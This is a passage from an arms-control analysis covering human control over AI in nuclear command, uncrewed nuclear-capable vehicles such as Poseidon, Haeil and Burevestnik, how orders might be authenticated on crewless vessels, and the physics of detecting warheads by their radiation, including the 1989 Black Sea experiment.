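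Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. One such firebreak might be a one-way data link that lets a warning tool send information to an officer's screen but carries no commands to the weapons. Engineers from two countries could discuss this design without revealing where either country had installed it.

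Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them. Domestic auditors with security clearances could examine systems that no foreign inspector will see, and publish a short finding without the details. In the United States, they could report to Congress, which controls the budget. A foreign government would have less reason to trust the finding, especially if the auditors answered to the officials they were auditing. Neither China nor Russia has a legislature independent enough to play Congress's role.

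### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth making

People who favour pledges can point to how fast the norm has spread. Pentagon staff found the idea odd in 2021, and it is now the stated position of seven nuclear states. A leader of one of those states who wanted to let software decide whether to launch would have to break a public promise. A pledge can also constrain a government from within. Officers and lawyers can cite it against a bad proposal, and the U.S. pledge of 2022 became a binding order to agencies in 2024.

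But that order apparently lapsed in June 2026, and no foreign government could have prevented it. Pledges have also not slowed the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026), Kimball quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data. Using AI this way does not break a promise to leave the final decision to humans. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

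False comfort from the pledge would do the most harm if commanders relied on it. Suppose U.S. planners assumed that a Chinese officer would hesitate before treating an ambiguous event as a nuclear attack. They might then approve a conventional strike they would otherwise have ruled out, such as one near a Chinese early-warning radar. If software had replaced that officer's judgment, the pledge would have made war more likely.

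The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, partly supports both views. The United States destroyed its biological weapons at about that time and kept to the ban. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Biological weapons tempted military planners much more than automatic launch systems do today, because no nuclear state has an obvious reason to give up its leader's control. The human-control pledge is therefore easier to believe in ordinary times. It would be least reliable from a government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike and saw automatic retaliation as the only answer.

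On balance, the pledges are worth making, as long as nobody plans military operations on the assumption that they will be kept. They have few drawbacks, and they give diplomats a reason to start talking about definitions and false alarms. A legally binding treaty, which Kimball would prefer, would make cheating more politically damaging but would not make the software easier to inspect.

McGuire would add a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Satellites could at least photograph the ships, aircraft and other vehicles involved, and inspectors might board them, but inspectors would still struggle to tell from the software how autonomous a vehicle was.

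## Uncrewed systems that carry or could carry nuclear weapons

Only Russia and North Korea have publicly declared a nuclear role for an uncrewed undersea vehicle. Many other uncrewed vessels are big enough to carry a nuclear weapon, but their owners have announced no plans to use them that way. A few raise suspicion mainly because they are large and their owner says little about them.

A platform's size alone is weak evidence that it can carry nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed platform also needs wiring for arming signals, launch equipment that engineers have certified as safe, and a base with guards and secure storage. The B-1B bomber has plenty of room for nuclear weapons but lost its nuclear role in the 1990s. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, called for a study of whether the Air Force could feasibly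 restore that role.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that President Putin announced in 2018 as a weapon against coastal targets. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives its length as 24 metres, its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. In 2018, Russian state media put the warhead's yield at up to 2 megatons, while some other reports suggested an implausible 100 megatons.

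In October 2025 Putin claimed a successful test of Poseidon. He said a submarine had launched it with a booster engine and that Poseidon's reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time". He did not say how far it travelled, so even if the claim is true, it does not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean.

The Khabarovsk, the submarine meant to carry the Poseidon, first put to sea on August 17, 2026, six years after it was due to enter service. It can reportedly hold six Poseidons. Russian experts expect the first patrols before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the Moscow newspaper Izvestia.

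The same account gives Poseidon a top speed of 60 to 70 knots and describes it as very hard to detect. It is unlikely to be hard to detect at that speed, because anything that large and fast would make a lot of noise. Travelling 10,000 kilometres would take about three and a half days at 65 knots, but more than three weeks at a much quieter 10 knots.

Whether Poseidon creates a new command problem depends on where it waits. If it stays aboard the Khabarovsk until Moscow orders an attack, a crew guards it and checks the order, much as a submarine's crew does with its missiles. But Dmitry Boltenkov, one of Izvestia's experts, says Poseidon could also wait alone in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. A nuclear weapon would then spend weeks or months with no person nearby.

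Boltenkov was describing a capability, not an announced plan. 凤凰网 also reports that experts expect Russia to build more carrier submarines so that one is always on patrol. A constant patrol would matter less if the weapons could remain deployed without a submarine.

### Haeil

North Korea's Haeil, which means "tsunami", is a smaller undersea drone that state media first described in March 2023. They said one had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before its test warhead exploded. In April 2023 they claimed that another version, Haeil-2, had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours, an average of about 14 kilometres an hour, or nearly 8 knots. A drone with that range could reach ports in South Korea and western Japan. In January 2024 state media reported a test of a third version, Haeil-5-23, but gave few details.

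South Korea's military said in 2023 that the claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. *The Next Wave* (Burt, 2024), a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, also gives a technical reason to doubt them. It finds that even in ideal conditions, military drones may last no more than a day under water, at a few knots. But a larger hull can hold more batteries, so three days may be possible.

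North Korea has not demonstrated a nuclear warhead in Haeil. Analysts think it might carry the Hwasan-31, a small warhead of unknown yield that state media showed in the same month as Haeil's first test. The claim that Haeil could raise a "radioactive tsunami" is doubtful because underwater explosions are an inefficient way to make waves that travel far. Haeil could much more plausibly contaminate a harbour. In 1946 the United States exploded a 23-kiloton bomb under water at Bikini Atoll, and the spray left many of the target ships too radioactive to clean.

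### Burevestnik, between missile and aircraft

Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which in theory lets it fly much farther than a missile that burns fuel. Putin said in October 2023 that Russia had tested it successfully, but many Western experts were sceptical of the programme, according to the Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). Two years later, Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

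Russia is still working on the Burevestnik cruise missile. In August 2026, two Russian aircraft that track missile tests arrived at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another launch, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). In the podcast *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024), Decker Eveleth describes using satellite images to identify a probable base for the missile about 300 miles north of Moscow, near a national nuclear storage facility.

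Burevestnik does not come back, like a missile, but it can fly for many hours, like an uncrewed aircraft. An ICBM's half-hour flight leaves a leader little time to reconsider, but during a 15-hour flight a leader could easily want to call off the attack. Russia has not said whether Burevestnik can receive a recall order.

Arms treaties have not cleanly separated missiles from drones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia later argued that this definition covered American armed drones. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return to base. By that test, Burevestnik would count as a missile, and so would a Poseidon launched on a leader's order. A Poseidon left waiting at sea would be harder to classify.

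### China's large undersea vehicles

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed extra-large undersea vehicles, including the AJX002, which analysts estimate to be 18 to 20 metres long. The AJX002 is not much shorter than Poseidon, but China has not announced a nuclear role for it, and there is no public evidence of one. Vehicles of this size can also lay mines, gather intelligence or carry conventional torpedoes, and a navy might want many of them for those jobs.

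China's silence does not settle whether the vehicles are conventional. Burt cautions that governments publicise some new weapons for their own purposes and keep others secret. Nuclear guards and storage next to the vehicles at a base, or a test of a vehicle with a reactor, would be better evidence. Until such evidence appears, the most reasonable assumption is that the vehicles are conventional.

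### What U.S. policy allows

The United States appears to have no public policy that expressly forbids or authorises nuclear weapons on a reusable uncrewed platform. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not mention them. Section 1638, the 2024 policy statement, favours "positive human actions" in carrying out a nuclear order but does not require the people taking those actions to be aboard. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that the United States and China agree not to put nuclear weapons on such systems. Neither government has publicly agreed to this.

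President George H. W. Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines in 1991, and Navy guidance has since described keeping them off as general policy. That policy is the closest thing to a rule at sea, and it would seem to cover uncrewed surface ships too. But it is not a law, and the government already plans to depart from it with a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. Congress has told the Navy to have the missile in service by 2034, mainly for crewed attack submarines, and in December 2025 President Trump announced a class of crewed battleships that would also carry it.

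The B-21, the Air Force's new bomber, is the central case among aircraft. It can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The Air Force designed it to be able to fly without a crew eventually, but plans to keep people aboard for nuclear missions. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told Congress in 2016 that he wanted a pilot in the loop, particularly for a bomber with a nuclear role. His statement is good evidence of what commanders preferred, but a later commander could disagree.

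### Uncrewed ships with room for missiles

The American vessels most likely to raise questions are large uncrewed ships with interchangeable cargo. The Navy has wanted such ships for years but has persistently struggled to field them (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). On September 29, 2026, the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium-sized vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A month later, one medium-sized uncrewed vessel was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

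The Navy has also sought larger vessels, the Modular Surface Attack Craft, that could switch between surveillance, strike and other missions. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* reports that a compromise version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill would have limited at least the first batch to designs that never carry a crew. Leaving out cabins and life support saves money, but it would also leave no room for guards or a launch team if the Navy ever wanted to put a nuclear weapon aboard.

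Uncrewed ships can already carry missiles in shipping containers. In 2021 the Navy fired a conventional SM-6 missile from a container launcher on the deck of the uncrewed ship Ranger. The Army uses a closely related launcher on land for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The same kind of container might therefore hold the planned nuclear cruise missile, but the Navy would have to make the missile fit, certify the launcher and the ship's electronics, and arrange secure storage and loading. There is no public sign that it intends to do any of this. These ships are better described as possible carriers than as nuclear-capable.

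The Navy's extra-large undersea drones belong in the same group. In June 2026, House lawmakers urged the Navy to move them from experiments to operational use faster and asked for a briefing on their payloads by March 1, 2027, according to Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026). The article does not mention a nuclear payload.

### Section 226

Section 226 of the negotiated defence bill of December 8 is titled "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". It grew out of a provision in the House Armed Services Committee draft, though the negotiators may have reworded that provision. The draft gave the Navy 180 days to ensure that its uncrewed surface vessels, both in service and planned, could operate autonomously when communications fail or when satellite navigation and timing are unreliable.

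The draft also required a briefing on how well the vessels could "execute preauthorized mission tasks without continuous human control" and how well they could follow preset rules to change, resume or end a mission when they lost contact.

The requirement makes sense for conventional forces. CNAS expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in a war, so a vessel that stopped whenever it lost its link would be of little use. For nuclear weapons, the phrase "preauthorized mission tasks" is a problem because it could cover firing a missile at a stored target as well as steering around a storm.

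The draft did not distinguish between them and did not mention nuclear weapons. A ban on automated launch decisions, like the one the Senate committee approved in June, would have partly filled that gap. The Navy could also meet the draft's requirement with vessels that navigate by themselves but keep their weapons locked until someone sends a code.

The final wording may still change. The House and Senate each published a version of the bill on December 8, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

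### How an order would reach a weapon

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that no known nuclear command system has a button that directly ignites a missile's engines; people pass the order along instead. An uncrewed nuclear-armed vessel would come much closer to having such a button.

| Step | Missile submarine crew | Bomber crew | Uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the order | Operators monitor several channels and can repair a fault | Crew listens by radio and satellite | A receiver listens, and nobody can repair it |
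| Check that it is genuine | Officers compare the message with sealed codes | Crew members do the same | Software checks a code or digital signature |
| Unlock the weapon | The order reportedly supplies the combination to a safe that holds a launch key | Crew enters an unlock code | A computer passes the unlock code to the weapon |
| Lose contact | Captain tries other channels and follows standing orders | Crew turns back unless it has received an order to attack | Software follows a stored rule |
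| Face capture | Crew can resist, flee and destroy codes | Crew can flee or divert | Sensors and locks must work by themselves |

On the surface, an uncrewed ship could receive orders by satellite, as a crewed one does. Under water, the physics is much less favourable. Seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. The distance over which a signal falls to about 37% of its strength is called the skin depth:

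δ ≈ 503 / √(σ × f)

Here δ is the skin depth in metres, σ is the water's conductivity (about 4 siemens per metre) and f is the frequency in hertz. A very-low-frequency signal at 20,000 hertz has a skin depth of about 1.8 metres. Burt gives the depth limit for such signals as roughly 20 metres, where less than one part in 70,000 of the original strength remains.

Lower frequencies reach deeper. Russia has a transmitter that works at about 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres, so by the same standard its signal would be usable down to roughly 300 metres. It would be far too weak at Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres. A Poseidon waiting for orders would have to stay much shallower, float an antenna towards the surface, or listen for acoustic signals.

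Sound travels well through water, but it is slow and carries little information. A signal would take about 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. Echoes and noise could garble it, and an enemy could hear it.

### How software would check the order

The vessel would next have to confirm that the order came from the right people. Commanders on shore could sign the message digitally with a secret key, and the vessel would check the signature with a different, public key. Someone who captured the vessel would find only the public key, which cannot sign new orders. Two officers on shore could each hold part of the secret key, so that neither could sign alone. A serial number in each message would let the vessel reject an old order that an enemy had recorded and sent again.

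The drawback of a signature is its length, which is 512 bits for a common type. At 50 bits per second, a modest speed for very-low-frequency radio, it would arrive in about ten seconds. But the United States' former extremely-low-frequency system reportedly needed about 15 minutes to send three letters, and at that rate the signature would take about nine hours. A short code based on a secret that the vessel also holds would be much faster to send, but anyone who opened the vessel might extract the secret.

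Good cryptography could make forged orders harder to pass off than they are today, but it could not replace everything a crew does at this step. Software can verify an order's signature, but it cannot determine whether officers on shore signed the order because of a false alarm. A submarine crew has little information about the wider world either, and it is trained to carry out valid orders. Still, its members can notice that an order makes no sense, for example because it arrived during an exercise, and ask for it again.

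### Unlocking the weapon

U.S. nuclear bombs and air-launched cruise missiles have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Warheads on submarine-launched ballistic missiles lack these locks, so control depends more on the crew. A crewless vessel would need a lock on the weapon itself. The vessel could pass the code from the launch order to the lock without storing it, so anyone who seized the vessel before the order arrived would not have the code.

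Many warheads have a further safeguard, a sensor that prevents arming until it detects the expected conditions of an attack, such as the strong acceleration of a missile launch. The sensor would work normally in a missile fired from an uncrewed ship. A sensor for a warhead that travels to its target inside a slow undersea vehicle would be harder to design, because conditions during the final approach are much the same as during the rest of the patrol. The weapon would then depend more on codes and on the vehicle's estimate of its position.

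### When contact is lost

An undersea vehicle may be out of contact for most of its patrol, so its software can infer almost nothing from a lost link. The cause could be depth, jamming, a broken antenna, or the destruction of the government that was supposed to send the order. On a surface ship, by contrast, losing the satellite link for an hour means that the ship has a fault or is under attack.

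The safest rule for a vessel that loses contact is to keep its weapon locked and eventually return to base. U.S. bombers have long followed a version of this rule. In an alert, they can fly towards their targets, but they turn back unless they receive a further order. However, an enemy who can jam the signal can prevent the weapon from being used. Letting the vessel fire after a long silence would solve this problem, but an equipment failure such as a broken antenna could then start a nuclear war.

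Britain leaves this problem to the officers of its missile submarines. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed. The officers must first satisfy themselves that it has been, reportedly through checks that include listening for BBC radio. Programmers could write such checks into software, but before the vessel sailed they would have to think of every innocent explanation for silence.

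An intermediate rule would let the vessel navigate, hide and return by itself, but not unlock the weapon without a fresh code. This would fit both the draft behind Section 226 and the promise to keep a human in the loop. But the vessel would depend on communications as much as a U.S. missile submarine does now, so the state would gain little from removing the crew.

### Capture and tampering

Foreign militaries have already seized or interfered with American uncrewed systems. In 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater glider that was collecting ocean data in the South China Sea. China returned it and said it had been a hazard to navigation, according to Burt. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed.

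Neither incident led to fighting. A commander may be more willing to seize or ram a vehicle when nobody aboard can be killed. If the vehicle carried a nuclear weapon, seizing or ramming it could start a crisis, especially if the commander did not know about the weapon.

Designers could make a stolen weapon less useful. Sensors in the hull could detect drilling or an opened hatch and erase the codes. The weapon's lock could shut permanently after several wrong attempts, and a small internal mechanism could destroy parts the warhead needs without setting it off. But a sensor sensitive enough to catch a careful thief might also react to a collision or a storm and disable a weapon its owner was relying on.

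The vessel could also sink itself, but that would leave plutonium or highly enriched uranium on the seabed. Others could recover it even from deep water, since the CIA raised part of a Soviet submarine from about 5,000 metres in 1974. An escort ship could guard the vessel more reliably, but the mission would then need a crew and the vessel would be easier to find.

Removing the crew eliminates the danger that someone aboard might steal or misuse the weapon, but the people who write the software, load the codes and maintain the vessel would still have access to it. A flaw they introduced could affect every vessel of the same type.

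### Why a state might want them, or refuse

The best argument for these weapons is that they could survive a surprise attack on a state's missiles and leaders. The state could scatter small vehicles across the ocean, where an enemy would struggle to find them all. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the initial exchange of warheads. A vehicle with a reactor could in theory stay out far longer than a crewed submarine, because food, sleep and morale don't limit it. Vehicles without a reactor have much less endurance, and Burt considers limited power the main obstacle to uncrewed undersea craft.

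The other common argument for these weapons is that they could get past missile defences. Poseidon would approach under water, and Burevestnik could fly low and take a roundabout route, so neither would meet interceptors designed for warheads falling from space. But Russia does not need Poseidon to get through today, because the main U.S. system for protecting the homeland from ICBMs has had only a few dozen interceptors, while Russia has more than a thousand deployed warheads. Russia may want insurance against a much larger American defence in the future, or it may mainly want to frighten people.

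Poseidon is too slow to stop an enemy's next strike. Its attack would take days or weeks to arrive, and the war might be over by then. If leaders agreed to a ceasefire in the meantime, they would need a way to recall a vehicle that is hard to contact by design. Nuclear-powered weapons also pose a risk in peacetime. In 2019, an explosion during work that U.S. officials linked to Burevestnik killed at least five Russian specialists.

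Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships would also make little economic sense for the United States. Navies like uncrewed ships because they are cheap enough to lose, but nobody would treat a ship carrying a nuclear warhead as expendable. Guards, storage and certification could easily cost more than the Navy saved on crew. The United States already has quiet missile submarines that can survive an attack, so an uncrewed force would add little.

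North Korea has more to gain from uncrewed systems because its submarines are few and noisy. But its leader would have to let a warhead leave port with no loyal crew aboard to guard it, and trust that only he could control it.

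## Detecting a warhead from its radiation

Removing the crew from a vessel removes many of the outward signs that it carries a nuclear weapon, but the warhead still gives off radiation. Every known nuclear weapon contains at least several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are radioactive. A portable detector can find a typical plutonium warhead within seconds from ten metres away. At 100 metres, detection takes most of an hour in ideal conditions, and through two metres of seawater it is not realistically possible.

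### What plutonium and uranium emit

Only neutrons and gamma rays (high-energy photons) travel far enough from a warhead to be useful for detecting it. Most of the neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without anything hitting it. How often this happens depends on the isotope, the version of an element with a particular number of neutrons in its nucleus.

Weapon-grade plutonium is about 93% plutonium-239, which rarely splits on its own. Another 6% is plutonium-240, an impurity that splits tens of thousands of times more often. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) reports that a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, nearly all because of the plutonium-240. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits fewer than two a second.

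Fetter and his American and Soviet co-authors calculated the radiation from four simplified warheads. The two with 4 kilograms of plutonium would each emit about 400,000 neutrons a second. The third, with 12 kilograms of enriched uranium inside a layer of depleted uranium, would emit 1,400. The fourth, which also had a uranium core but was designed as a worst case for detection, would emit only 30. The team doubted that either superpower had a warhead so hard to detect, but conceded that someone could probably design one. In *Simulating the Passive Neutron and Gamma Signatures of Containerized Nuclear Warheads* (2023), Sonder, Prünte and colleagues modelled a slightly modified version of the plutonium design and got a reasonably close figure of 280,000 neutrons a second.

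Gamma rays are better for identifying a material, because each isotope emits them at its own set of energies. Plutonium-239 has a strong line at 414 kiloelectronvolts (keV), uranium-235 has one at 186 keV, and a decay product of uranium-238 has one at 1,001 keV. But dense metal absorbs gamma rays, especially at low energies, and a warhead contains a lot of it. In one of Sonder and colleagues' models, a heavy layer around the core cut the plutonium's gamma signal more than a millionfold, while many neutrons still escaped.

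Uranium is hard to detect from its radiation because it emits few neutrons, and the gamma rays from uranium-235 are weak and easily absorbed. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) notes that passive gamma methods tend to target uranium-238 or plutonium instead.

### Signal, distance and background

The rate at which a detector counts neutrons from a warhead is roughly:

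C = S × A × ε × e^(−d/L) / (4πr²)

S is the number of neutrons leaving the warhead each second, r is the distance to the detector in metres, A is the detector's area in square metres, and ε is the share of arriving neutrons that it counts. The neutrons spread out over a sphere of area 4πr², so doubling the distance cuts the count to a quarter. *Emission and Absorption of Radiation* (Fetter and Mozley, 1990) explains the exponential term, which is the fraction of neutrons that gets through a thickness d of material. L is the thickness that reduces the number to about 37%.

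The detector also counts neutrons that cosmic rays produce, at a rate B. Over a time t it records about B × t of these, but the number fluctuates by chance, with a standard deviation of √(B × t). Fetter and his co-authors count a signal as real only if it exceeds five standard deviations:

C × t ≥ 5 × √(B × t), which means t ≥ 25 × B / C²

The signal falls with the square of the distance, and the measurement time rises with the square of the factor by which the signal falls. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the signal to a quarter and makes the measurement take 16 times as long.

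In this example, their plutonium warhead emits 400,000 neutrons per second (S) equally in all directions. Their "transportable" detector weighs about 100 kilograms, has an area of 0.3 square metres and counts 14% of the neutrons that reach it. The example assumes a constant background of 50 neutrons per square metre per second, which the inspector knows exactly, and no hull, fuel or cargo between the warhead and the detector. At 10 metres in air, the signal is 400,000 × 0.3 × 0.14 / (4π × 10²), or about 13 counts a second.

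In the underwater case, the warhead is two metres below the surface and the detector is just above the water. The example treats seawater as fresh water, in which the number of fast neutrons falls by 63% about every 9.7 centimetres.

| Path | Signal, counts per second | Background, counts per second | Time to pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres of air | 13 | 2.1 | 0.3 seconds |
| 100 metres of air | 0.13 | 2.1 | 49 minutes |
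| 2 metres of seawater | 0.0000004 | 2.1 | About 12 million years |

An inspector at 10 metres would need to count for longer than 0.3 seconds, because the formula is unreliable when only a few neutrons are counted. At 100 metres the main difficulty is the background. The signal is only 6% as strong as the background, so if the inspector's estimate of the background is off by 6%, counting for longer can't establish whether a warhead is present. The example also leaves out absorption by air, as Fetter et al. do at these distances. Including it would remove about a third of the signal at 100 metres and lengthen the measurement to nearly two hours.

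Water stops neutrons well because it contains a lot of hydrogen. A hydrogen nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron, so a collision can take away most of the neutron's energy, as when one billiard ball hits another. Shure (1964) found that the flux of slow neutrons from a fission source in water fell by a factor of more than a billion between 15 and 140 centimetres, partly because the neutrons spread out as they travelled. The figure in the table ignores neutrons that arrive after slowing down, so the real signal would be somewhat stronger. But even if it were 1,000 times stronger, the test would still take about 12 years.

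Gamma rays penetrate water better, but not well enough for detection from a distance. Based on Fetter and Mozley's figures for light elements, about one in a million 1,000 keV gamma rays would cross two metres of water without losing energy. To detect a warhead on a submerged vehicle, inspectors would need the vehicle to surface or would have to get a detector almost against its hull.

### The Black Sea experiment

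The best public test of such calculations took place on July 5, 1989, aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet Union wanted to limit ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles. The United States replied that nobody could verify such a limit, and the U.S. Navy opposed any inspection that might reveal which of its ships had nuclear weapons, since its policy was to neither confirm nor deny their presence. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) recounts how the Soviet government tried to break the impasse by inviting scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to measure a real warhead.

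Soviet scientists disagreed about what detectors could do. One academician had claimed that they could find a warhead from kilometres away, according to Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, an account by the American organiser. The Soviet navy left one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tube and removed the others, and the teams tried seven detectors. The most informative results came from these four:

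| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma detector | On the launch tube, about 0.7 metres from the warhead's centre | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | Passing at about 30 metres and at 76 to 80 metres | Located the warhead on both passes |
| Soviet sodium iodide gamma detector | On a vessel passing alongside | Did not detect the warhead |
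| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |

A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce a ten-minute limit. Cochran recalls that he and Fetter added some "setup and calibration periods" and collected about 24 minutes of data. The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the same instrument could have identified the two materials from about 4 metres above the warhead.

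They also worked out how far away a simple gamma counter, which does not measure the energy of the rays, could have detected the warhead. With a uniform background, the range was 13 to 20 metres. But the background on the ship varied about twofold over 30 metres, partly because steel contains traces of natural radioactive elements. This variation reduced the range to between 2 and 5 metres, and a bigger detector or a longer count would not have increased it. The American team concluded that the detector on the passing vessel had picked up radiation from the Slava's steel.

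The helicopters' detectors had an area of about 2.5 square metres, eight times that of the detector in the worked example. The crews divided the ship into ten zones and compared the neutron count in each with a threshold of three standard deviations. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) report that on the nearer pass the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, compared with a threshold of 2.5. On the farther pass it gave 2.9, slightly above the threshold of 2.7.

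That second detection was probably partly luck. By the inverse-square law, 6.9 counts at 30 metres should fall to about 1.1 at 76 metres, and Fetter and von Hippel also put the signal at about one neutron a second at that distance. At that rate, a typical pass would have fallen short of the threshold. The experiment is strong evidence that a helicopter could find this warhead from 30 metres, but much weaker evidence that it could do so from 76 metres.

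Conditions were also unusually good for detection. The launcher was above deck and unshielded, the scientists knew where the warhead was, and the ship ran on gas turbines, so no reactor was adding neutrons. The warhead also contained a lot of plutonium. In later meetings, scientists from both countries agreed that warheads behind shielding, near a reactor or without certain isotopes would be extremely hard to detect this way. Nobody tested a warhead deep inside a hull or a ship whose owner was trying to mislead the inspectors.

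Belyaev and colleagues add that the helicopter system had found nuclear weapons on several U.S. warships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the carrier America. If true, this would answer some of the doubts about favourable conditions. But the United States did not say what those ships carried, so outsiders cannot tell how many detections were correct or how many weapons the helicopters missed.

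### False alarms and missed warheads

A detector can report a warhead that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). As with missile-warning software, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. With a threshold of three standard deviations, chance alone sets off an alarm in about 0.13% of measurements. A helicopter that measures ten zones per ship would then raise a false alarm on about 1.3% of unarmed ships. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cuts the false-alarm rate to about one in three million measurements, but shortens the detection range for the same counting time by nearly a quarter.

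Other false positives have physical causes that no threshold can remove. Near a nuclear reactor, the neutron flux can be up to 100 times the natural background, so neutrons from a vehicle like Russia's Poseidon might come from its engine rather than a warhead. Depleted-uranium ammunition emits gamma rays at some of the same energies as a warhead. Sonder and colleagues also simulated a fake warhead in which californium, a strong neutron emitter, replaced the plutonium. The neutron readings outside its container were almost identical to those from the real weapon. A state might want such a fake if an agreement gave it credit for dismantling warheads.

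False negatives matter more when the question is whether an uncrewed vessel is armed. A reading no higher than background rules out only sources strong enough to detect. In the worked example, a one-minute count at 100 metres would usually detect a source only if it emitted more than about 2.8 million neutrons a second. That is seven times the output of the plutonium warhead and 2,000 times that of the uranium warhead with depleted uranium around it, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from a background-level reading about whether either was aboard.

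A null reading is much stronger evidence at close range. U.S. and Russian inspectors used neutron detectors under New START to confirm that objects their hosts had declared non-nuclear were not warheads. They held the detector near the object for a set time, so they knew the distance and could see what they were measuring. The National Academies expect that future inspections with gamma detectors would also need to measure how much shielding the container provides. Otherwise, a low reading could mean either that the container is empty or that its walls are thick enough to block the radiation.

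### Sending radiation in

Passive detection measures the radiation a warhead emits on its own. In active interrogation, an inspector directs neutrons or high-energy photons at an object and measures the radiation that comes out. One method, radiography, works like a medical X-ray and reveals dense objects, including warheads and shielding. The other splits some of the uranium or plutonium nuclei and detects the neutrons they release.

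Active interrogation helps most with uranium. Fetter and his co-authors calculated that in one minute a passive neutron detector could find their worst-case uranium warhead from at most 30 centimetres away, and that a pulsed neutron source would extend the range to between 6 and 10 metres. The method adds little for plutonium, because even the strongest portable source of the time, placed 25 metres away, would cause only about as many fissions as the plutonium already undergoes by itself.

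The range stays short because the radiation spreads out twice, once on the way to the warhead and again on the way back. The signal therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the distance cuts it to a sixteenth. Operators can compensate with a stronger source, but people nearby then receive a larger dose.

Inspecting a weapon aboard an armed vessel raises further problems. Neutrons from the source bounce off the steel, fuel and water around the weapon, and many of them reach the detector, where they can overwhelm the signal. Radiography needs equipment on both sides of the object, so a missile might have to come out of its launch tube. The owner would also need proof that the beam could not damage the weapon or the vessel's electronics. An uncrewed vessel has no sailors to protect from radiation, which removes one objection, but inspectors and dockworkers would still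 be close by.

Some of these difficulties disappear in space, where researchers have recently proposed ways to check satellites for nuclear weapons. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) describes a narrow photon beam that barely spreads, so the signal falls with the square of the distance instead of the fourth power. There is no air to scatter the beam and nobody to irradiate. Huber calculates that 69 inspecting satellites could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites within five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. He notes that on Earth, active systems for screening cargo from a distance have only been demonstrated, although simpler X-ray scanners are common.

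Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, proposes using natural radiation as the beam for detecting warheads in space. In some orbits, fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field would knock neutrons out of a warhead's uranium, about four million a second on average. He calculates that a small inspecting satellite could detect these neutrons from 4 kilometres away in about a week. There are far fewer such protons at sea level, so the method could not find a warhead on a ship from that distance.

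### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

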